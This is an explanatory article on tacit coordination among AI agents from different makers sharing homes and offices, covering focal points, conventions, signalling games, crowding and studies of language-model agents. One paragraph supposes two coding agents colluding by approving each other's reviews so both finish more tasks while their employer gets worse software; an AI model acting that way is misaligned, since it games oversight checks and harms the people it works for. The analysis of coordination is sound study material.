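# How AI agents from different makers come to coordinate in a shared home or workplace

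## What coordination means when agents share a home or an office

An AI agent is software that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. In many homes and offices, several agents from different companies now act on the same thermostats, files and calendars. Nobody designed them as a team, but their actions can still come to fit together, which sometimes benefits the people around them and sometimes doesn't.

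A flat might have four agents. A heating agent from the thermostat's maker keeps the rooms warm, and an energy-saving agent from the electricity supplier tries to cut the bill. The two residents each have a personal assistant, made by different companies, that can switch devices on and off and write to the household calendar. At six in the evening, one assistant sets the study to 21 degrees, and fifteen minutes later the energy-saving agent lowers the setting to 18. The assistant can read the new setting but may have no way to find out which agent changed it or why.

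In an office, coding agents from three companies might edit the same codebase while scheduling agents book the same people and rooms. One coding agent might delete a file that another is halfway through changing, or two scheduling agents might both try to book the last free hour on Thursday.

### Agents in use in late 2026

The flat and the office are invented, but the products are real. Most of them run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Amazon offers its assistant Alexa+ on Echo speakers and Fire TV, in a browser and in an app, and includes it with a Prime subscription. TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* reports that the company opened it to all US users after about a year of early access. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists early access in 20 countries for an assistant that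 controls devices and edits calendar events, lists and reminders. If one person in a home switches to it, every compatible speaker and display there uses the new assistant for everyone who lives in the home, and the household can't switch back. Apple set 13 November 2026 as the sale date for HomeView, its first smart-home display, which comes with a test version of the upgraded Siri.

A speaker's brand is a poor guide to the model behind it. Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* that the new Siri relies on Google's Gemini technology. Alexa+ used Anthropic's Claude along with other models when it was announced, according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*. Two residents with rival assistants may therefore be using closely related models.

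In offices, software development has gone furthest in using agents from different makers together. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, outside tools carry it out, and the result goes back to the model until the task counts as complete. GitHub, a site where software teams keep and review shared code, has its own agent, Copilot. In February 2026 GitHub (2026) added Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and a user can assign one task to all three. Each then submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes for review. GitHub's *Pick your agent* recommends running the agents in parallel to get competing approaches. According to GitHub's *About third-party agents*, the user can also choose which model an agent runs on, so two sessions of the same agent may use different models.

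Outside software, Microsoft (2025) introduced Copilot agents meant as teammates for a team, a project or a meeting. In a companion announcement, Microsoft (2025) described a registry of all the agents in an organisation, soon to include "shadow agents" that the IT department never approved. A company that needs such a registry presumably does not know which agents it is running. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects most business customers to use several models, although Amazon sells access to many models and has an interest in that forecast.

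People can combine different agents, but they often don't. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 2,807 public code repositories (shared project folders) in which agents had submitted work. In 40.2% of them, at least two agent pull requests were open at the same time, but only 122 repositories (4.3%) had open pull requests from two different agents at once. Most of the overlap came from several runs of the same product.

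### Two agents and two time slots

A mixed group consists of agents that differ in maker, underlying model, instructions or learning method. Its members coordinate explicitly when they fit their actions together by exchanging messages or following an agreed protocol. They coordinate tacitly when their actions come to fit together without any message or agreement.

Suppose two scheduling agents have to set a joint meeting for 10:00 or 15:00 and cannot message each other. If they choose the same hour, the meeting happens and each scores 10; otherwise, each scores 0. The first number in each cell is agent A's score, and the second is agent B's.

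| | B chooses 10:00 | B chooses 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 10:00** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses 15:00** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both agents choosing 10:00 is one, because if either agent alone moved to 15:00, its score would drop from 10 to 0. Both choosing 15:00 is another. In a third equilibrium, each agent tosses a fair coin to pick its hour. They then meet half the time and score 5 on average, and neither can do better by changing only its own choice, because the other's coin toss makes both hours equally good.

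An agent that has worked out all three equilibria still does not know which hour to pick. A convention settles this by having everyone follow the same one of several equally good ways of acting, such as "take the earliest free hour." But if one company's agent always takes the earliest hour and another's always takes the latest, they score 0 every time, which is worse than tossing coins.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can switch a light on or off without losing points, or lose 5 points to show the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean the cat, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own reading as the usual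 or natural one. Gemini did well when paired with a copy of itself (self-play) and badly when paired with an agent made independently (cross-play). Newer and more capable models were not reliably better.

Suppose the agents are scheduling electrical loads instead of a meeting, and the same two hours are slots for a car charger and a tumble dryer on a circuit that can carry only one at a time. If the agents choose different slots, each earns 10. If they choose the same slot, they trip the breaker and both earn 0. The equilibria without chance are now "A early, B late" and the reverse, and "take the earliest free hour" fails because it sends both agents to the same slot. Two copies of one agent, with the same information and no source of randomness, will trip the breaker every time. Similarity helps agents match but makes it harder for them to differ, so whether a mixed group is at a disadvantage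 depends on the task. Here the agents need a rule that gives them different roles, such as "the charger goes first".

### Lookalikes

Agents coordinate when each one's choice depends on what the others have done or what it expects them to do, and the result suits them all well enough that none has reason to change its choice. A household's logs can show a tidy pattern even when the agents aren't coordinating.

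Agents that are good at finding a common hour can still be bad at cooperation that requires a sacrifice, which has a different structure. Suppose the two personal assistants share a hot-water tank, and each can ask for a little water or a lot. If both ask for a little, each scores 6. If one asks for a lot and the other for a little, they score 8 and 1. If both ask for a lot, the tank runs cold and each scores 3. Whatever the other assistant does, asking for a lot earns 2 more points. The considerate outcome, 6 each, is therefore not a Nash equilibrium of a single round, so something else has to sustain it, perhaps a designer's instruction or the prospect of meeting again tomorrow.

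Collusion is coordination that benefits the coordinating parties and harms others. The standard example is sellers whose algorithms keep prices high. In an office, two coding agents that review each other's work could approve everything, so that both finish more tasks but their employer gets worse software. This would be collusion because it harms the employer, whether or not the agents communicated to arrange it.

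Agents can appear to coordinate when they are only responding to the same cause. The dishwasher and the washing machine both start at half past midnight because electricity gets cheaper then. Each agent would do the same if it were alone in the flat, so the test for coordination is whether the behaviour changes when the other agents are removed. A shared signal can also produce real coordination. Drivers stop at a red light because they expect the cross traffic to move, and the light would be useless if only one of them obeyed it. A log of what each agent did and when will often fit both explanations.

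Shared habits can mislead an observer in the same way. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a storage space, without telling them they shared it. In one run, two agents with unrelated problems each had to find the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answers as "eighth_term". One of them later opened the entry, found the other's number, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own answer. An observer reading the log would see information pass from one agent to another, but the two had only chosen the same name. The other two agents each held half of a calculation, and each looked up the half it was missing. Abrahamsson and colleagues call both events coordination in a loose sense, but only the second kind meets their stricter definition, which requires agents to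 manage a dependency between their tasks.

### Five routes

Agents can come to coordinate in five ways, which differ most in what an agent has to be able to observe.

| Route | How the actions come to fit | What an agent must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared expectations | Each agent picks the option it expects the others to pick | The options and their names; nothing about the other agents |
| Common signals | Each agent acts on the same outside event | The signal, such as a tariff, a clock or an outage notice |
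| Traces | One agent's action leaves a lasting change, and another acts on it | The shared file, setting or memory, at some later time |
| Repeated reaction | Each agent adjusts to what the others did before | The others' past moves, or their effect on its own results, over many rounds |
| Messages | Agents tell one another what they will do or want done | A channel that reaches the others, in a form they can interpret |

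Coordination is explicit only when agents send messages. Relying on shared expectations takes the least perception and the most reasoning, since each agent has to find the option that stands out for the others too (a focal point). Agents can coordinate through traces without knowing that anyone else exists. In the arithmetic experiment, the storage space listed the names of entries but not who wrote them, and agents still found and used each other's results. Repeated reaction takes time, so it suits a heating agent that adjusts the same radiator all winter better than two coding agents that work on the same file only once.

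The routes also overlap. The 18 degrees on the study thermostat is a trace. If the assistant raises the setting again, and the energy-saving agent lowers it again every evening for a week, the two are reacting to each other's moves. They may settle on 19.5 or keep reversing each other's changes. How much each agent can see depends on the equipment, which in many homes uses Matter, a standard that lets several companies' apps control the same device.

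### What kind of evidence exists

Most of the evidence comes from outside homes and offices. Research on pricing algorithms provides market data and simulations of algorithms repeatedly reacting to one another. Laboratory games with language models, like the one with the light, cover expectations, traces and messages. They isolate one mechanism at a time and leave out nearly everything else that happens in a household.

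Public code offers the best evidence from real use on mixed groups of agents at work. Xu and colleagues took one pair of simultaneously open pull requests from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two. Among the pairs they could test, 41.7% of those from different agents conflicted, compared with 19.8% of those from the same agent. Some of the conflicts look like failures in the time-slot games. In 15.1% of all the conflicts, both pull requests had created the same new file with different contents, and in 26.8%, one had changed a file that the other had deleted.

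Most of the raw gap may reflect which agents turn up in mixed pairs, rather than an effect of mixing makers. In their later paper *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. Mixed pairs conflicted 43.3% of the time and same-maker pairs 28.3%, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.078). They also calculated that mixed pairs would conflict 37.4% of the time if each agent kept the conflict rate it has with its own kind, which is close to the observed 41.7%. They no longer claim that mixing makers raises the conflict rate. The merge test also detects only clashes of text. Two changes can merge cleanly and still break the program, and *Before the Pull Request* (2026) points out that agents may pick the same task or duplicate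 a fix before there is any pull request to record.

There is less field evidence on the rest of office work. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) studied an agent in real work teams, which could give it the same access to files as a human colleague. The study covered one agent from one developer, so while it shows how people work with an agent, it provides little evidence about how agents from different makers work with each other.

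No field study of independently built agents sharing real homes appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest work uses simulated homes and, usually, one agent. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can carry out a user's instruction in a software model of rooms and devices. In *HomeLoop* (2026), an agent running Google's Gemma model passed 73 of 174 trials in ten simulated homes, each with 52 to 118 devices and no other agent controlling them. *Simulating the Resident* (2026) explains why real data are scarce: collecting them is expensive, requires long and invasive observation of people's private lives, and covers only a few homes, whose residents and devices may not be typical.

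## Choosing alike without contact: focal points and shared expectations

Two scheduling agents that cannot message each other may still book the same hour if one hour stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how people manage this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960). In his example, a couple lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she expects him to go. They find each other if both think of a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a place a focal point.

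Thomas Schelling tried puzzles in which people had to match each other's choices without communicating, using a sample he admitted was unscientific. When the prize depended on naming the same side of a coin, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. In a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the top left one. Two people drawn at random from that sample would both have ticked it about a third of the time, whereas random ticking would produce a match one time in sixteen. He also asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if no place or time had been set. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

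Which option stands out depends on who is choosing and what the other options are. Schelling suspected that people chose Grand Central as a meeting place partly because they were in New Haven, Connecticut. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would have met, while four others each chose a different crossroads. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, people chose the crossroads.

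Focal points can also resolve a conflict of interest. If two parachutists have to meet and both dislike walking, the one who lands nearer the obvious meeting place walks less. The other still goes there because they can't communicate to propose somewhere else. A heating agent that prefers 21 degrees and an energy-saving agent that prefers 18 might both accept 20 because it is a round number, much as sellers can settle on a round price.

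### From one meeting to a convention

When the same problem recurs, the previous solution becomes the obvious choice, and a convention can form. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in a 1969 book that started from Schelling's coordination games, according to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*. Wikisum's *Lewis*, a set of graduate students' notes, summarises his definition of a convention as a regularity in a recurring situation that everyone follows, expects everyone else to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do.

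*Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses greetings as its example. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works once a group has settled on it. Lewis (2016), in *Convention (an excerpt on coordination and higher-order expectations)*, treated language use as the same kind of problem. A word or signal has its meaning because speakers and listeners expect the same one. An agent can perfectly follow a regularity such as "a lit lamp means someone is home" and still fail Lewis's second condition because it has no good reason to expect another company's agent to follow it too.

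Language models from different makers might choose alike because companies train them on large and overlapping collections of human writing. In that writing, "heads" usually comes before "tails", and people meet at noon more often than at 11:40. Two models could pick up the same habits and make the same choice without reasoning about each other. Schelling's puzzles are famous enough that a model may even remember the answers. But human writing also contains conflicting habits, such as counting from one and counting from zero, and each company trains its models further in its own way.

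### Models and people with the same lists

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games that economists had already run with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 questions, one of which listed Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. A player told to "pick" chooses any option, a player told to "guess" tries to name a partner's choice, and two players told to "coordinate" score only if they choose the same option. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

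Aharon and colleagues measured agreement by multiplying the probability that two randomly drawn players gave the same answer by the number of options. If n players choose among k options, and m<sub>j</sub> of them choose option j, the score is k × Σ m<sub>j</sub>(m<sub>j</sub> − 1) / [n(n − 1)]. Random choice scores about 1, and full agreement among five options scores 5. If six of ten players choose one of five options and the other four choose another, two randomly drawn players match with probability 42/90, or 0.47, and the score is 2.3.

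The main analysis covers seven models released in 2024 or 2025: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI. They agreed more than people did under "pick", but their lead shrank under the other two instructions. Under "coordinate", they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models agreed more when they all came from one family.

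| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, "pick" | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, "coordinate" | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, "pick" | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, "coordinate" | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People barely beat chance until they have a partner to match, and then their scores jump by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. The models' scores rise by 0.15 to 0.29. Most of their agreement was already there when they had no partner, so it looks more like shared habit than like reasoning about someone else. (The paper is not consistent about Nottingham. Its text has people ahead even of models from a single family, but in these figures Llama beats them.)

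Individual questions show where the models failed. Most people who had to match a partner chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of prizes, people overwhelmingly chose "win money" and scored 4.33. The models leaned towards "win chocolate" and scored 2.71, slightly less than when they were choosing without having to match anyone. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979, apparently because it is the only prime number on the list.

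When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favored Florida, while the models nearly always chose whichever option was listed first. Some of the models' responses included the explanation that another language model would probably do the same. Choosing the first option works if both agents see the list in the same order, but two assistants may well list a household's devices in different orders. Aharon and colleagues then told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, and the models switched almost entirely to Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models then agreed with each other about as much as people did (2.86 against 2.88), but a model that chose Ontario would still not match a person who chose Florida.

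In a home, an agent has to match some of the residents' own choices. When Aharon and colleagues pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the "coordinate" score for Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone. Telling the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham reduced the gap to 0.49. The same kind of prompt also helped the models agree with one another, and they were nearly unanimous on the Saturday-night question.

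The models did well in a game where the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each decide who should get each disc on a board. If they agree, that player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices by university students. The model and the students together earned 60.8 points across the games, compared with 51.5 when both sides were students. A fixed rule that gives each disc to the nearer player earned more, at 65.6. Distance is an obvious way to divide the discs, even for a player who gets less as a result.

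### The cat, the dog and the light

Hayler and colleagues studied zero-shot coordination in cases without an obvious answer. In zero-shot coordination, agents built independently have to work together at their first meeting, without practising or talking beforehand. Their designers may agree on general principles in advance but not on a solution to the particular game.

In Cat and Dog, the game with the light described earlier, Alice sees the animal and Bob guesses what it is. Either player can also stop the game, for 1 point if Alice does it and 0.5 if Bob does. Both players receive the same score.

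Let q be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. If he always guesses, signalling earns 10 with probability q and loses 10 otherwise:

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

Showing Bob the animal costs 5 and then earns a certain 10, so it is worth 5. Signalling is better only if 20q − 10 > 5, so q must exceed 0.75. If the two meanings seem equally likely, q is 0.5 and signalling is worth nothing on average, which is less than Alice would get by stopping the game. When Bob sees only the light, he should guess if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal and otherwise take the 0.5.

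The threshold depends on the stakes. If a correct reading gains G, a misreading loses L, and the plain but less efficient route gains S, signalling is the better choice when q, the probability of a correct reading, is greater than (S + L)/(G + L). Suppose an assistant switches the heating to "eco" to tell another company's agent that the flat is empty, with G still at 10 and S at 5. If a misreading does no harm (L = 0), the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure that the other agent will read the signal correctly. If a misreading leaves the front door unlocked and L is 90, it needs to be more than 95% sure.

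Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the lit bulb in opposite ways. Gemini noted that neither meaning was inherently better, which made signalling risky, but it signalled anyway because an action usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the lit bulb as a warning of a dog and did not consider stopping the game. If both stick to these readings, q is 0 rather than 0.5, and they lose 10 every time.

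A model with a fixed reading does very well with a copy of itself, so self-play is a poor test of how well it coordinates with other models. The gap between self-play and cross-play is clearest for what Hayler and colleagues call code agents, models that write a program for both players in advance. They tested five, one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In self-play, the two players, Alice and Bob, come from the same program. In cross-play, they come from different programs, and the score is an average over both ways of assigning the roles.

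| Who plays Cat and Dog | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both players from one program | 9.75 |
| Programs that one model wrote on separate occasions | 2.41 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 |

The drop from 9.75 to 2.41 occurs even though the maker stays the same. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 when two written on separate occasions were paired. Gemini's programs always agreed with one another. So a common maker helps only if its model makes the same arbitrary choice every time.

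Text agents, which choose each move as they play, had trouble coordinating even with copies of themselves. Some models playing Alice turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, which told Bob nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 in self-play. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, because as Alice it showed the animal about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it showed the animal only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for either animal. It apparently relied on its copy sharing a convention that it did not follow itself. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually played the safe strategy of showing the animal as Alice and stopping the game as Bob when they saw only a light.

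### When wording helps and when it misleads

The GPT models showed the animal more often in Cat and Dog when "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", and translating the game into German also shifted several models' choices. The wording should not have mattered, since the scores stayed the same. Many code agents used alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on". Some of them still matched the cat with "on", while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "off". In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so two assistants in a bilingual home could apply the same alphabetical rule and reach opposite answers.

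In one version of a small card game, two conventions were equally good, and programs written by different models converged on the alphabetical one, which paired A with 1 and C with 2. They averaged 9.53 out of 10. In the other version, only the reverse pairing could earn the full 10 every time. Some programs chose it while others used alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48.

The same split appeared in a game with several levers, where one lever was worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow next to it. Either lever could serve as a focal point. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-scoring lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

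This explains much of why one paper reports remarkable coordination and the other reports failure. In Aharon and colleagues' lists, players often have to notice one option that stands out, and if they fail to match, they only miss out on points. In Cat and Dog, two meanings are equally plausible, and players are penalized for guessing wrong. Hayler and colleagues' results support this reading. In a game where both players pick a cell in a large grid with a regular pattern, programs written by different models scored 0.93 out of 1, although the same five models lost points on average in Cat and Dog.

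The two papers also judge performance by different standards. Aharon and colleagues compare models with people, who aren't very good at these games either. With five options, the Llama models' Amsterdam score of 2.24 means that two answers matched about 45% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Agents matching at the models' rate would still fail to meet more than half the time, and in Cat and Dog a 45% chance of being read correctly would be a reason not to signal.

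Whether agents at work choose alike therefore depends largely on whether one option stands out. One probably does for schedulers choosing between Thursday at noon and Thursday at 16:40, but may not for agents interpreting another product's status light or file label. An option that stands out can also cause problems when agents need to choose differently. The two agents that both saved an unrelated answer as "eighth_term" had unintentionally converged on a focal point, and coding agents that create the same new file may be doing something similar.

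### Does more thinking help?

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps agents agree, as it should if they fail because they don't think about their partner. Aharon and colleagues varied how much GPT-oss reasoned and found that more reasoning did not improve agreement. At high effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then took the first item in a shuffled list. When the prompt placed it in Nottingham, it often chose 1978 over 2000 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league in 1978.

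Hayler and colleagues found that extra reasoning could hurt small models. GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it became more likely to invent a convention and assume its partner shared it. More reasoning helped newer and larger models, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 5, playing Alice, never showed the animal at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2.

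### A short text for every agent

Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add a short set of coordination principles to its agent's instructions. Their handwritten version tells the agent to avoid plans that rely on a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, or on roles that the players could just as well swap. They also had a language model write and improve such texts automatically. The resulting text is about two-thirds shorter than the handwritten one and advises actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner.

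Handwritten principles helped text agents coordinate almost perfectly in the game Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues tested every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 over five games each. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 without the principles, while every pair scored 5 in every game with them. Worked examples of good coordination in other games did not have this effect. The principles also raised the score of programs written by different models from −0.51 to 4.46. When models played with copies of themselves, the principles reduced serious failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2.

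With the principles, agents also stop using conventions that would have raised their scores. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, the players can risk a signal once, see the result and then keep its meaning. Even a pair that loses 10 in the first round can then earn 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 80. Without the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With them, both took the safe 5 in every round, for a total of 50. The principles also undermined the useful alphabetical convention in the card game, where the average for programs by different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

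Ten rounds may model a household better, since the same agents share the same devices there for years. A rule against arbitrary signals makes sense in the first round, but by the tenth the agents have a precedent, and the handwritten text makes no exception for meanings they have already established. Hayler and colleagues still prefer too little coordination to too much, because relying on a convention that doesn't exist can fail badly. They leave the right balance as an open problem.

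The principles can help even if only one company adopts them. If Alice shows the animal, Bob can see it and name it without the principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this as Alice without any added text, and scored 5 with every partner. If only Bob follows the principles and Alice signals anyway, he stops the game and they get 0.5 instead of risking −10. Having the careful agent move first helps most.

### Rules learnt before the task

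With only general principles, each agent must still work out what to do in a particular kitchen. *Great Minds Think Alike*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a way to prepare more specific advice, called Contextual Tacit Communication. The method uses a language model to score how well the agents' combined actions serve the team. It looks for situations in which agents acting separately are likely to get in each other's way or duplicate work, and writes rules for those situations. During the task, each agent looks up the rules that fit what it can see and follows them without sending messages.

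The method improved teamwork over the approaches it was compared with on three sets of tests for agents in simulated environments, including household tasks. It also ran faster than methods in which the agents send each other messages.

The agents don't communicate while they work, but the method has already prepared them as a team. They are therefore closer to people following an agreed protocol than to Schelling's couple separated in a department store, who had no plan for where to meet. For assistants from rival companies, someone would have to write a common set of rules and persuade each company to load it, including rules that require its own product to give way.

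## Reacting alike to the same signal: crowding and synchronised demand

Agents that respond in the same way to the same price, clock or status page act at the same moment, without predicting one another or even detecting that the others exist. For example, a dishwasher and a washing machine that both start at half past midnight put their combined load on the wiring, even though they aren't coordinating.

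Reacting alike to the same signal is harmless when there is enough capacity for every agent. For example, twenty agents can read the same weather forecast and close twenty sets of blinds. It becomes a problem when they all try to use something with limited capacity at once, such as a server, a meeting room or the transformer that supplies a street.

### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to a bar, based on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They can't consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more.

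Shared expectations help people who need to meet, but here they turn out wrong. If everyone expects a quiet night, all 100 people go, and if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes.

Arthur simulated the bar by giving each person a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. Individual rules kept going in and out of use, but on average about 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 people and 60% forecast fewer. If 70% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 for a while, only about 30 people would come, and more people would then start using rules that predicted around 30.

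The result depends on people having different rules. Arthur pointed out that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would turn up every week. He left readers to work out the case where everyone has the same set of rules. They would all follow the same most accurate rule, so the bar would be either full or empty. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013), a review of this and related games, also treats differing beliefs as necessary for using a limited resource efficiently.

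A formula shows how much variety matters. Suppose N agents each request something with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. It is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. Total demand averages Np in both cases, but its variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 100 people each go to the bar with probability 0.6, average attendance is 60. When they choose independently, the standard deviation is about 5, so attendance is usually between 55 and 65. When they all make the same choice, the standard deviation is 49, because everyone goes on 60% of nights and nobody goes on the rest. Watching one person wouldn't reveal the difference, because that person goes 60% of the time either way.

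Two agents setting a meeting do best when their choices have a correlation of 1, which a convention gives them. That same correlation is the worst case for agents sharing a limited resource. Independent choices are much better for them, and taking turns is better still, because it makes the correlation slightly negative and can keep attendance the same every week.

### Nine jobs and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied crowding among language models that had computing jobs to finish. Sixteen agents each had four rounds to complete one job. In each round, an agent chose server A, server B or waiting, without seeing what the others were choosing. Server B could complete two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and then could complete six, but the status report ran two rounds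 late and still listed it as down. When a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided which ones it accepted.

Shared information synchronised the agents even when both servers worked throughout. In one test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents chose server A first. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. When the counts were hidden, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

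To isolate the final round, Ezaki and colleagues fixed the earlier moves so that nine jobs remained. They then showed all nine agents a record of a job that had just succeeded at A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If all nine agents choose A, they complete 6 + 0 = 6 jobs. If seven choose A and two choose B, they complete 6 + 2 = 8. If each agent independently chooses A with probability 7/9, the split averages seven to two but varies. The agents then complete all eight jobs about half the time and 7.4 on average, which is about the best independent choices can achieve.

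Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups for each of five models, with all nine agents in a group using the same model. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 together chose server A in 859 of 864 decisions and completed almost exactly six jobs per group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs per group.

The record was accurate and helped some models. Sol's groups, for example, completed only 2.12 jobs without it. But when eight agents choose A, the ninth would be certain to succeed at B and has only a two-in-three chance at A.

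Crowding onto A did no harm when only six jobs remained, or when the agents had one more round. Similarly, all the appliances in a household can wait for cheap electricity without harm if the circuit can carry them all at once, or if the night is long enough for them to run in turn.

### A different number for each agent

Ezaki and colleagues next added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so they differed only in whether the agents in a group shared a number.

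| Average jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A almost equally often with identical and different numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), but identical numbers concentrated the choices of B in certain groups. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but chose it two-thirds of the time when the number was higher. A high number shared by all nine agents could therefore lead most of them to choose B. This happened in seven of the 24 groups, and those seven completed only two to four jobs each.

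Haiku ignored the number and always chose A, but it followed an explicit rule to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Haiku and Sol both averaged 7.46 jobs under that rule. Giving every agent a private number is therefore not enough when nobody knows whether another company's agent will use it.

The source of the number matters too. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one-third taking part. The prompt included a long identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

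That worked well when each agent had its own random identifier. When the four shared one, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Office agents working on the same numbered support ticket would share an identifier in this way. Unique identifiers caused a different problem when they began with their creation time. They all started with the same low digits, and more than 90% of agents took part.

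Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem, but 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. When the agents were given private random numbers, the models tested took part if the number was below one-third and stayed out otherwise, in all 768 answers. Ezaki and colleagues recommend that trusted code generate a fresh random number for each decision, instead of relying on the model to supply its own randomness.

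### Warning agents about the crowd

In the server experiment, telling agents that nine agents remained left Haiku unanimous and had no overall effect on Luna, although knowing how many others were competing might have led them to spread out.

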